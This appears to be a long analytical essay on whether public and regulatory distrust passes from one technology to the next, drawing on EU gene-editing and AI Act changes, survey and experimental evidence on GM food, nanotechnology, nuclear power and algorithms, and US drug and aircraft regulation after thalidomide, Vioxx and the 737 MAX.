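
The ruling was also hard to enforce, because no laboratory test can distinguish an edited plant from a conventional one with the same DNA. The 2003 rules had required labels on processed foods despite a similar problem, but in 2026 legislators treated the lack of a test as a reason to change the law. Under the 2003 rules, though, a laboratory could at least identify a GM soybean before anyone processed it.

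### What the 2026 law exempts

Governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019, which appeared in April 2021. The Commission proposed a law in July 2023. The Council, which represents member governments, adopted it in April 2026, and Parliament approved it on 17 June. According to the Commission, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then edited plants remain under the GMO rules, so the 2018 ruling will have governed them for ten years.

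The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants in which scientists have edited the existing DNA or added DNA from a species that breeders could have crossed with the plant. Category 1 is for plants that nature or conventional breeding could have produced, with limits on the number and size of the changes. The other plants it covers go into category 2. Plants with genes from species they could not cross with, such as the GM maize and soy of the 1990s, stay under the old law.

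| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Older kind of GM plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Authorities check that the plant meets the criteria | Risk assessment and authorisation | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| GMO label on food | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label on seed | Yes, as category 1 | Yes, as a GMO | Yes, as a GMO |
| Organic farming | Banned pending further study | Banned | Banned |
| National bans on cultivation under GMO law | No | Allowed | Allowed |

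The law is somewhat more lenient toward category 2 than the old rules were. Authorities may waive environmental monitoring in justified cases, and approvals normally have no time limit after their first renewal, instead of expiring after ten years.

Legislators excluded plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide from category 1, however small the change. Parliament asked for these exclusions, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, a reprint of Parliament's press release. The excluded traits match the two main traits of the first GM crops, Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soy and the insect-resistant maize of the same period. The stated reasons were that farmers might spray more, that weeds might become resistant, and that insecticidal plants could harm pollinators.

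Legislators acknowledged in the law's preamble that herbicide-tolerant crops can cause the same problems whatever technique the breeder uses, but the GMO rules still do not apply to tolerant crops bred using radiation. Marchant complained of this inequality in 2008. The law moved toward his position in most other ways, but it extended the inequality to gene editing.

The exemption is also limited to plants. Legislators explained that scientists knew less about the safety of edited animals, fungi and microorganisms. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, by Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, lists the lack of a similar route for edited farm animals and microorganisms among the law's remaining limitations.

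### Whether legislators thought the old rules had been too strict

Officials did say that the GMO rules were a bad fit for gene-edited plants. The Commission's 2021 study found that the requirements could be "disproportionate or inadequate" for these plants, and that scientists already had considerable evidence of their safety. According to *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops*, the Council similarly argued that the 2001 framework no longer suited precise changes that could leave no foreign DNA in the plant.

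This does not mean that legislators regretted the GMO rules. They found "no indication" that the requirements for the older kind of GM plant needed changing. At one point they also cited experience with GM crops, to explain that national governments should keep the power to ban the cultivation of category 2 plants because growing GM crops raises strong national and local feelings. If they learned anything from the backlash there, it was to let governments respond to future opposition.

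Competition was at least as prominent. The Council wanted to reduce external dependencies and give European companies a level playing field, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026). Jessica Polfjärd, the Swedish member who steered the law through Parliament, said that it had "chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security" (Agriland, *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*). Parliament noted in its press release that several edited crops were already on sale or well advanced outside the EU. European farmers could therefore see what they were missing, which they could not do when GM crops were new.

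The seed industry got much of what it wanted. AgNavigator's *EU embraces 'product-based' gene editing rules* (2026) described the law as a move toward a model large crop companies had long advocated, and named Syngenta, Corteva and Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, as beneficiaries. Campaign groups called the law a backdoor deregulation of GMOs, and critics quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused Parliament of failing farmers, consumers and breeders.

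A defender of the leniency view could answer that a preamble is unlikely to express regret. Twenty-seven governments negotiated the text, and few politicians would announce that a popular law had been a mistake. Ministers may have spoken more frankly in private. Records from Denmark, France and Italy would be the most useful for checking this, because those governments helped stop approvals in 1999.

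### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for choosing staff or assessing borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, that moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

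The delay could have a lasting effect, because a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can go on selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it does not change the design significantly. The omnibus also replaced a duty to make sure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning, and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk. National Law Review nonetheless warned companies not to treat it as a broad pause on regulation. The omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise some systems, including those that the largest online platforms build into their services.

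In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed the delay on unfinished technical standards, which would tell companies how to comply, and on the many governments that had been late in setting up the authorities that would check them. These problems had made compliance cost more than expected. The preamble also mentions competitiveness and the burden on smaller companies, but it does not name the United States or China.

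Others put more weight on pressure from business. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described it as an attempt to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. It noted that the EU had already weakened some environmental laws after opposition from business and the US government. A Commission official insisted that "simplification is not deregulation". The text included many of the proposals that the European AI Forum, an industry association, had called for, and the association welcomed it the next day in *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025).

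The same amendment made the AI Act stricter in one respect. It banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent (often called "nudification" apps), and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools intended for this purpose. It also covers general tools that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

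The ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the governments added it in 2026, after users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, made sexual images of real women and children. In the preamble, legislators cited the spread of nudification apps since the AI Act was adopted and described the images as sexual violence, particularly against women. So they were reacting mainly to harm that generative AI had already done, though the abuse of children online was familiar from older technologies.

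This contrast within one law is hard to explain if governments are generally in a strict or a lenient mood. Legislators postponed duties that cost many businesses money and that protect people from harms they may never notice, such as an unfair score on a job application. They acted within months against nudification apps, whose victims could describe what had happened to them. Few companies would defend the apps in public, and a ban would cost little.

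### Lesson or industry pressure

The Commission's general campaign to simplify EU rules cannot have started the gene-editing reform, because governments asked for the study in 2019 and the Commission proposed the law in 2023, two years before the omnibus on AI. The campaign may have helped the law to pass.

Lobbying alone does not explain the leniency either, because seed companies also wanted lenient rules in 1998 and did not get them. Something else had changed by 2026, and regret about the GMO years is one possibility. Another is that no backlash against edited plants had taken hold, although campaigners tried to start one by calling them "new GMOs". Europe had also grown more worried about its economy and its dependence on imports.

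A comparison with the United States supports the explanations other than regret. In March 2018, before the European ruling, the US Department of Agriculture said it had no plans to regulate edited plants that traditional breeding could have produced. The United States had never had a backlash against GM food as large as Europe's, yet its government drew the line in much the same place as Europe did in 2026. Both governments were dealing with plants that closely resemble conventional ones, and with companies that wanted to sell them. Europe needed an exemption because of the GMO controversy, but the controversy does much less to explain why Europe granted it.

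The omnibus is even weaker evidence, because it relaxed rules on AI itself and legislators cited experience with the AI Act, not with an earlier technology. The simplification campaign is a more plausible common cause. The European Commission (2025) aims to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized companies, and it presented its digital proposals as the seventh package in the campaign. A government with such a target will look for burdens to cut in every field, whether or not the field has had a scandal. AI companies would have asked for more time anyway, since the standards they needed for compliance were not ready.

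## Whether public distrust passes from one technology to another

The view that a scandal about one technology leads to stricter rules for the next usually depends on public distrust carrying over. Europeans who stopped believing officials about beef would also have to disbelieve them about GM soy, and parents angry about social media would have to be just as suspicious of chatbots. If people judge each technology separately, a scandal can still affect later rules through campaigners, legislators or old laws, but not through public opinion.

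Researchers have used surveys to check whether people who distrust one technology also distrust others, and experiments to test whether news of one technology's failure changes what people expect of other technologies.

### GM food and nanotechnology

The most direct survey evidence comes from the United States. In *Are attitudes toward labeling nano products linked to attitudes toward GMO?*, Akin, Yeo and colleagues (2018) surveyed a representative sample of nearly 3,000 adults. People who saw more risk in GMOs were more likely to want labels on products containing nanotechnology. The question included the arguments that labels would confuse customers and raise prices, and that consumers had a right to know.

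People seem to have judged nanotechnology partly by their opinions of GMOs. According to *Public opinion on GMOs might impact similar technologies in stores* (2018), a University of Missouri press release, people who thought GMOs were beneficial were less likely to want labels for nanotechnology, even if they saw little benefit in it. Heather Akin's explanation was that most people cannot keep up with every scientific advance, so they judge a new one by their past experience.

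Distrust could plausibly have spread from GMOs to nanotechnology because few people knew about nanotechnology. *Reevaluating Regulation* (Jun, 2016), a master's thesis on attitudes to science policy, cites a 2008 poll in which 49% of American adults had heard nothing at all about it. Their ignorance also makes it unlikely that distrust spread the other way. Still, Akin and colleagues claimed only "preliminary support" for a spillover, because they had found a correlation at one point in time.

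Ho, Goh and colleagues, in *Past debates, fresh impact on nano-enabled food*, compared people with favourable and unfavourable attitudes to GM food and also reported that these attitudes spilled over to food made with nanotechnology. In a 2021 NTU Singapore press release, Ho suggested that the effect might extend to other new food technologies.

The Genetic Engineering & Society Center's *Public Response to New Technologies in Food* (2015) summarises another American survey, of 1,117 consumers, which found that people judged GM food and nano-food on different grounds. Women were more likely than men to want labels on GM food, and more religious people were more willing to buy it, but neither sex nor religion seemed to affect opinions about nano-food. Consumers who wanted labels on nano-food were less willing to buy it, but those who wanted labels on GM food were no less willing to buy GM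 food.

Distrust of GM food passed to nano-food only in part, at most. If it had carried over completely, the same kinds of people should have been wary of both, for the same reasons. Some distrust could still have carried over, since two opinions can influence each other and also have separate causes. A limited transfer fits the lack of a public backlash against nanotechnology.

### Rival explanations for the link

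A common cause could produce the correlations even if distrust did not pass from one technology to another. Suppose distrust of the food industry has a correlation of 0.5 with fear of GM food and 0.5 with fear of nano-food, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The two fears would then have a correlation of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) even if neither influenced the other, so people who fear one would tend to fear the other.

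Earlier research suggests that people who distrust an industry are warier of more than one technology it uses. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite studies in which people who distrusted the food industry were more opposed to GM food, and others in which they were more reluctant to buy food made or packaged with nanotechnology. A preference for natural products could also make people wary of both GM food and nano-food. In *Label it or ban it?* (2018), a survey of 1,001 people in Singapore, this preference was among the factors associated with views on labelling or banning nano-food. Politics may also matter, since Jun cites research in which liberal Americans saw more risk in nanotechnology and wanted more regulation of it.

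Researchers can adjust for trust by comparing only people who trust institutions equally. This helps if the differences in trust existed before the scandal. But a scandal may itself lower trust in officials, which may then make people wary of the next technology, as Kasperson and colleagues supposed. In that case, the adjustment removes the effect the researchers want to measure. They cannot tell from a single survey which happened, so their estimate of the transfer may be too low with the adjustment and too high without it.

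A general dislike of technology is a less likely common cause, because people's opinions of science in general are only weakly related to their opinions of particular technologies. The National Science Board's *The Relationship between General and Specific Attitudes about S&T* (2018) analysed a 2016 American survey that used five-point scales. People who rated the benefits of science one point higher rated the danger of GM food and nuclear power only about 0.2 points lower. For water pollution, the difference was less than 0.01 points. The link was slightly stronger for nanotechnology. The Board suggested that people may rely more on their general attitudes when a technology is new to them.

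A questionnaire can also create the link it is meant to measure. In a chapter of Bauer's collection, the psychologists Daamen and van der Lans describe interviews with 197 people in Leiden. The interviewers asked what each person thought of new technology in general, then asked about nine areas, including nuclear energy, computers and genetic engineering, and then repeated the first question word for word.

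At the start of the interview, people's general opinion of technology had a correlation of 0.16 with the average of their opinions of specific technologies. By the end, the correlation was 0.51. The correlation with their opinion of nuclear energy alone rose from 0.03 to 0.36. Most people had probably been thinking of computers when they first heard the word "technology", and the interview then brought other technologies to mind. Nearly half gave the same general answer both times, but 72% of those who changed it moved toward the average of their specific answers. People who took a strong interest in technology were no harder to influence.

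People's answers shifted in the same way when the question was about nuclear power, so the vagueness of "technology in general" does not explain the result. In a national survey of 1,065 people, the researchers asked for opinions of nuclear power. Three weeks later, they asked about its advantages and disadvantages and then asked for an overall opinion again.

A survey that asks about GMOs shortly before nanotechnology could therefore make the two opinions look more closely related than they normally are. Spreading the questions through the interview or randomizing their order reduces the problem. But Daamen and van der Lans also offer another interpretation, in which people outside surveys likewise judge things by whatever comes to mind most easily. A scandal in the news would then work like an earlier question in an interview, making people warier of a new technology for as long as they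 were still thinking about the old one. This fits Downs's account of how attention rises and falls. Earlier questions can also push answers in the opposite direction, so a bad enough scandal might even make the next technology look safe by comparison.

### What the Fukushima accident changed

An accident that happens during a survey provides better evidence, because people do not choose whether they are interviewed before or after it. The International Social Survey Programme was interviewing people in 32 countries in 2010 and 2011 when the Fukushima nuclear accident occurred in Japan on 11 March 2011. Vogl's *Fukushima Effect on Environmental Attitudes* compares answers from before and after that date. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average perceived danger of nuclear power stations rose from 67 to 76, while environmental concern barely changed, from 49 to 48.

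The accident therefore alarmed people about nuclear power without making them more concerned about the environment as a whole. This is evidence against a broad transfer of distrust, but a close test of spillover would require data on opinions of another technology. The index of environmental concern combined nine questions, some about what people were willing to do, and someone could become afraid of chemical plants without answering any of them differently. Countries also held their interviews at different times, so the groups interviewed before and after the accident may have contained different mixes of countries.

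Vogl's other results weaken the case for a single common cause of all such worries. Among people interviewed after the accident, those with more education or more trust in others and in institutions saw less danger in nuclear power but were more concerned about the environment. But women scored higher than men on both measures, as did people with post-materialist values, who care more about self-expression and quality of life than about economic security.

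Comparisons between countries give some support to the idea that distrust passes from one technology to another. Using data from just after Fukushima, Yamamura (2012, *Experience of technological and natural disasters and their impact*) found that people in countries with more experience of technological disasters thought a nuclear accident more likely. Experience of natural disasters made no such difference. This suggests that people put industrial and nuclear accidents in the same category, rather than becoming gloomier about every risk after any disaster.

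However, a country with many industrial accidents may also have weak inspectors and careless companies. Its people would then have good reason to worry about reactors even if the earlier accidents had not frightened them. The finding also concerns what people think will happen, so it does not show that they want stricter rules.

Averages can hide opposite reactions to the same event. In Pew Research Center polls cited by Jun, US support for nuclear power fell from 47% to 39% after Fukushima, and opposition rose from 42% to 52%. But Jun also cites a study in which liberals came to see nuclear power as much riskier after the accident, while conservatives came to see it as much less risky. If a scandal divides people about the technology that caused it, it may also divide them about the next one, so an average change close to zero would not show that nobody had changed their mind.

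### When one AI system fails

The strongest experimental evidence of transfer concerns AI alone. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In the basic design, one group read about serious mistakes made by a government algorithm, and another read the same story about a human employee. One story came from a news report about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 without explanation. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in similar work for a different state.

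| Work and participants | Another algorithm will fail (1–7) | Another person will fail (1–7) | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks, 202 people with a technical background | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
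| Consumer complaints, 200 online workers | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

The differences are small to moderate, but they appeared in each kind of government work and even among people with technical training. Longoni and colleagues attribute them to a belief that algorithms are much alike. Participants rated algorithms as more alike than people doing the same jobs (5.60 against 4.46), and this belief statistically accounted for most of the difference in the unemployment study. Participants' scores on a 16-question test of AI knowledge did not affect the results.

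Two changes to the story removed the effect. When participants read that the algorithms had little in common and had been trained by different contractors, they expected about as many mistakes from another algorithm as from another person. The same happened when the second algorithm only assisted a human official who made the final decision. Both results suggest that distrust spreads within the categories people use, and that information can change those categories.

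After a failure, people seem to generalize less about brands than about AI. In a further study with 299 participants, Longoni and colleagues compared a failure by an algorithm, a person and a brand. The rating for another algorithm was 5.14, compared with 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. They also cite research in which a scandal did spread between brands when the first brand was typical of its kind. For example, a scandal about Burger King's meat made people think less of Wendy's. Most social media scandals have concerned companies' conduct. If people blame Facebook rather than the technology, these results suggest that their distrust will not spread as far.

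The experiments have limits as evidence about regulation. Every participant read about a failure, and without a comparison group that hadn't, the studies can't show how much the news raised the number of mistakes people expected. They show only that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. The second algorithm also did similar work for a similar agency, so it was more like another brand of the same product than a different technology. Participants answered within minutes, before ChatGPT had been released. People who have since used several chatbots may see more differences between AI systems, or fewer.

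In four of the studies, Longoni and colleagues also asked about consequences. Participants who had read about an algorithm were less willing to apply for help from an agency that used one, and they trusted a police department much less if it used one to prevent child abuse. Their greater expectation of mistakes accounted for only about 25% to 30% of these differences. Some of the rest may come from a reluctance to deal with algorithms in such matters at all, which participants might have felt without reading about any failure.

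People who expect a machine to fail don't always want to punish its maker. Earlier research that Longoni and colleagues review found people less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was, and more forgiving of a company whose algorithm had caused harm. A failure could therefore lead people to avoid AI without demanding a law against it.

### From Facebook to AI

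Zhang and Dafoe's June 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans is the best-documented survey on distrust of a social media company and attitudes to AI. Two months earlier, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified to Congress about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Each respondent rated how far five organisations, chosen at random from a list of 15, could be trusted to develop AI.

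Respondents to Zhang and Dafoe's survey had less confidence in Facebook than in any other organisation they were asked about. More than four in ten had no confidence in it, although 44% had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" in general. This may not be a spillover from the social media scandal, because respondents in a smaller pilot survey in July 2017, before the scandal, already trusted Facebook much less than the others. Distrust of the organisations developing and managing AI also did not pass to the technology, since people who trusted them less were no less likely to support developing AI. Zhang and Dafoe noted that this differed from earlier findings about other new technologies.

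People can support both developing AI and regulating it, and the survey is less informative about support for regulation. 82% of respondents agreed that AI and robots needed careful management, so a scandal could not have raised that figure much. But respondents also ranked privacy, surveillance and digital manipulation among the problems most likely to affect many people. These harms are familiar from social media, but AI could also cause them itself, and the press was covering them heavily at the time.

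Other studies find that trust in institutions and trust in AI go together. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes, people in Taiwan who had little trust in government and business also trusted AI less. A common cause would produce this pattern. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans to test whether trust predicted support for slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI. It measured trust in the government, AI companies and AI itself, so it cannot show whether anger at social media companies has the same effect.

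A scandal's effect on support for regulation may also depend on who takes the blame. Zhang and Dafoe cite one study in which people who distrusted others wanted more government regulation even if they thought the government was corrupt, and a later one in which people preferred regulation if they trusted the government more than large companies. Consistent with the later study, the survey of food consumers found that people who trusted the government to manage GM food were more likely to want restrictions on it, though the Genetic Engineering & Society Center reports no such link for nano-food.

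On this reasoning, a scandal that mainly discredits a company, such as Cambridge Analytica, should increase support for regulating the next technology, because people still have a regulator they trust more. A scandal that mainly discredits the regulator, such as mad cow disease, could reduce that support, or lead people to demand a new regulator or an outright ban. A single score for all kinds of distrust would hide this difference.

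### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Experiments have shown that a short text can change people's views on regulating a technology. In an online experiment by Brodeur, negative messages about AI's effect on the environment increased support for regulating it and reduced support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. Brewer and Wilson found that people who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, found that exposure to automated accounts that pose as people on social media made participants more supportive of regulation.

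In all these experiments, participants read about a technology and then answer questions about the same one. It is much harder to find an experiment in which people read about a social media scandal and then answer questions about regulating AI. Such an experiment would rule out common causes by assigning the texts at random. Besides a social media scandal and a neutral text, it should include a scandal unrelated to technology, such as one at a bank, because any bad news might make people angrier or gloomier. None of the texts should mention AI.

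If the bank scandal raised support for AI rules as much as the social media scandal did, the effect would have little to do with technology. Participants should answer the questions about AI before any about trust, to avoid the problem that Daamen and van der Lans found. Researchers should also ask about rules with a stated cost, because Downs expected support to fall once people knew the cost. They should ask again some weeks later.

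The experiment would need roughly 130 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.35 standard deviations, the size of the smaller effects in the AI studies. An effect that has to pass from one technology to another is probably weaker. Detecting one of 0.1 standard deviations with the same probability would take about 1,600 participants in each group, or nearly 5,000 altogether. A null result from a few hundred people would therefore be very weak evidence that distrust doesn't pass between technologies.

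The effect of social media scandals would be hard to measure, even in a large experiment, because almost every participant has already heard about them. Years of such news may have changed many people's minds even if one more article changes nobody's. Researchers could choose an obscure scandal or a less familiar pair of technologies, but the results might not apply to Facebook and AI. They could also prepare for the next accident by regularly surveying people in several countries about AI, GM crops and nuclear power. This would allow the comparison that was possible for Fukushima, with opinions of other technologies in place of general environmental concern.

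## Whether it matters that one agency handles both: medicines and aircraft

When the same agency reviews both the discredited product and the next one, a scandal can make it stricter toward the second even if public opinion doesn't change. Legislators may pass a law that applies to everything the agency reviews from then on. Officials may also become more careful on their own, because they don't want to approve the next disaster. Either effect could last long after the public has lost interest. American medicines and airliners are good cases because companies can't sell either until a federal agency approves them.

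### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug amendments

In the late 1950s the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States largely escaped these birth defects because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), declined to approve the drug.

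Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was already promoting a drug bill, mainly to lower prices, but it lacked support in the Senate. According to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, a heavily revised version passed in October 1962 because of the thalidomide tragedy. The scandal also shifted the bill's focus away from prices, and most of the provisions on price competition had gone by the time it passed.

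Under the old law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a set period. The 1962 amendments required companies to wait for the agency's approval and to prove that a drug was both safe and effective. They also led to tighter control of trials. Previously, companies could give unapproved drugs to any qualified investigator, provided the label marked them as experimental.

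The new requirements did not closely fit the disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so requiring proof that it worked would not have kept it off the market. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think the amendments would not have stopped thalidomide. Laboratories did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the birth defects, and trials of the time may have been too small to detect them. Kelsey had kept the drug off the US market under the old law.

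This scandal also improved the regulator's reputation, whereas British officials lost credibility over beef. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that Kelsey's refusal was the most vivid event in building the FDA's reputation. Americans could therefore support a stricter law out of trust in the agency that would apply it. A survey that measured only distrust of regulators would have missed this route from scandal to stricter regulation.

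### How much the law slowed new drugs

At the end of the 1950s, companies introduced more than 50 new chemical entities a year in the United States, after reviews that took seven months on average. Introductions fell by more than half in the years after 1962. In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the first cost-benefit analysis of the 1962 amendments. He weighed what consumers gained from fewer ineffective drugs against what they lost when companies did not introduce effective ones. According to the university's Becker Friedman Institute, he found that the net cost to consumers was about the same as a 5% to 10% tax on every prescription.

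Peltzman's estimate depends on how many of the missing drugs would have been useless. If most were, the law did little harm by keeping them out. Critics challenged Peltzman on this point, which is hard to settle because nobody can test a drug that no company developed. According to a 1977 Cato Institute essay, policymakers had responded very coldly to such attempts at measurement.

Companies in Britain, which had only a voluntary scheme of safety checks until the 1970s, also got fewer new drugs for their research money in the 1960s, but the decline was less steep than in the United States. This is some evidence that the American law explains part of the decline there, and that something else, perhaps a shortage of easy discoveries, explains the rest.

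New drugs for high blood pressure kept coming onto the market in Britain between 1963 and 1973, while the FDA approved none, according to another essay from the Cato Institute. The backlog shrank after new managers took over the responsible FDA division. Congress had not relaxed the law, so at least some of the delay must have come from how particular officials used their discretion.

Carpenter's explanation starts with those officials. An agency that approves a harmful drug faces identifiable victims, angry senators and newspaper headlines. If it delays a useful one, the patients who suffer usually never learn that a treatment existed. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) likewise argue that the FDA gives too much weight to errors of commission (approving a bad drug) relative to errors of omission (withholding a good one), and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. *Drug Kingpin*, a hostile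 review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, accepts much of this explanation and complains that defensive officials have held up vaccines, painkillers, artificial joints and even fat substitutes.

But Carpenter does not think that one catastrophe created this caution. The magazine Asterisk quotes his objection to the common belief that "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy". The belief is understandable, since Congress had also required safety reviews in 1938, soon after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. But the FDA was extending its control well before thalidomide. According to Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, its officials began in the 1950s to prefer large controlled studies to doctors' testimonials, and insisted on approving package inserts and marketing brochures in advance. In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2007)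 dates the emergence of American drug regulation to between 1947 and 1961, and the consolidation of the FDA's reputation to the years after that.

If he is right, Peltzman's method overstates the delay caused by the 1962 law, because the agency would have caused some of it anyway. The two accounts are still compatible on the main point, which is that the thalidomide scandal gave legal force to practices FDA officials already favoured and made them politically hard to abandon.

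Concern for reputation does not always make a regulator stricter. In the 1980s, people with AIDS protested publicly against slow approvals, which made the harm from delay visible too. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised decisions by fixed deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. It also describes a study led by Carpenter, which found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The 1962 law stayed in force throughout, so a law passed after a scandal can continue to bind an agency while other pressures change how strictly it works.

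### Approvals after Vioxx

The case of the painkiller Vioxx can be studied more closely because the date is exact and the FDA kept figures. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people blamed the FDA for approving it and for reacting slowly to warnings.

Two years later, companies and analysts thought the FDA had become more cautious. KFF Health News' *Experts Say FDA More Cautious in Approving New Drugs* summarises a New York Times report that the agency had approved only one of 14 less innovative drugs from fiscal 2005 on the first attempt, the lowest rate in at least ten years. Lee Simon, a former head of an FDA division, said reviewers feared their decisions would come back to haunt them. The FDA denied any change. Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen dismissed the complaints as "just major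 kvetching" by companies with poor drugs.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later published the full record in *Prescription Drug Performance Goals* (2012). The FDA gives "priority" review to drugs that promise a significant benefit over existing ones, and "standard" review to the rest. The table shows the share of innovative drugs in each group that the FDA approved at the end of its first review, with the number of applications in brackets.

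| Fiscal year of application | Standard review | Priority review |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 40% (25) | 59% (17) |
| 2004 | 35% (23) | 55% (20) |
| 2005 | 18% (22) | 71% (21) |
| 2006 | 31% (26) | 75% (16) |
| 2007 | 41% (34) | 75% (16) |

The FDA aimed to decide standard applications within ten months, so it decided most of the fiscal 2004 ones after the withdrawal. The clearest comparison is therefore between 2003 and 2005. First-round approvals of standard drugs fell by more than half, then recovered within two years, while first-round approvals of priority drugs rose. Carpenter's theory predicts roughly this pattern, because officials risk much less criticism for refusing a drug that adds little to existing treatments than for refusing a breakthrough.

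But the fall from 40% to 18% means four approvals instead of ten, and a difference that size could plausibly be chance. The rate in the GAO's data was also only 8% in fiscal 2000, long before the withdrawal, so whether 2005 was the worst year in a decade depends on which drugs one counts.

A fall in applications may also have contributed to the drop in approvals. In 2007 the FDA approved 19 new medicines, the fewest in 24 years, and announced about 75 new or stronger "black box" warnings, twice as many as in 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Say New Approach by FDA Has Led to Decrease Approvals*. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, replied that the agency could not approve drugs that nobody had submitted.

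The centre's figures, in FDA's *CDER 2007 Update*, partly support her. Approvals of new priority drugs fell from 15 in 2005 to 8 in 2007, and applications for them had fallen from 17 in 2005 to 7 in 2006. Her explanation works less well for standard drugs, whose approvals fell from 15 in 2004 to 5 in 2005. Drugs approved in those years had typically spent about two years under review, and companies had filed almost as many applications in 2003 (12) as in 2002 (13). Perhaps the fairest answer is an FDA spokesman's, in California Healthline's *Federal Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Rx Drugs*, that any effect of the criticism was "very hard to quantify".

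The effect on the law is easier to see. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require a safety plan for a risky drug, such as one that lets only certified doctors prescribe it. The following year the agency missed its deadlines for both priority and standard drugs, the only time it missed both between 2000 and 2010. FDA officials and companies told the GAO that the new safety plans had taken extra time. The FDA could require these plans for any new medicine, including types unrelated to painkillers.

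The FDA also became stricter about diabetes drugs. It had approved them if they controlled blood sugar, but in December 2008 it told companies to show that new ones did not cause an unacceptable increase in heart disease. Vioxx had made heart risk a prominent concern, but so had Avandia, which researchers had linked to heart attacks in 2007. Avandia was a diabetes drug, so it was much closer to the products the new requirement covered.

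### The 737 MAX and the 777X

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that took its data from a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017 and had left much of the checking to Boeing employees whom it authorised to act on its behalf. Investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the software.

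Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It required the FAA to approve the company employees who check aircraft designs on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. It also barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system.

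The first aircraft affected were two more versions of the 737 MAX. The FAA certified the smallest, the MAX 7, on 3 August 2026, more than eight years after its first flight. New requirements in the legislation had significantly prolonged the process, according to Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026). The FAA certified the largest, the MAX 10, in October (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*).

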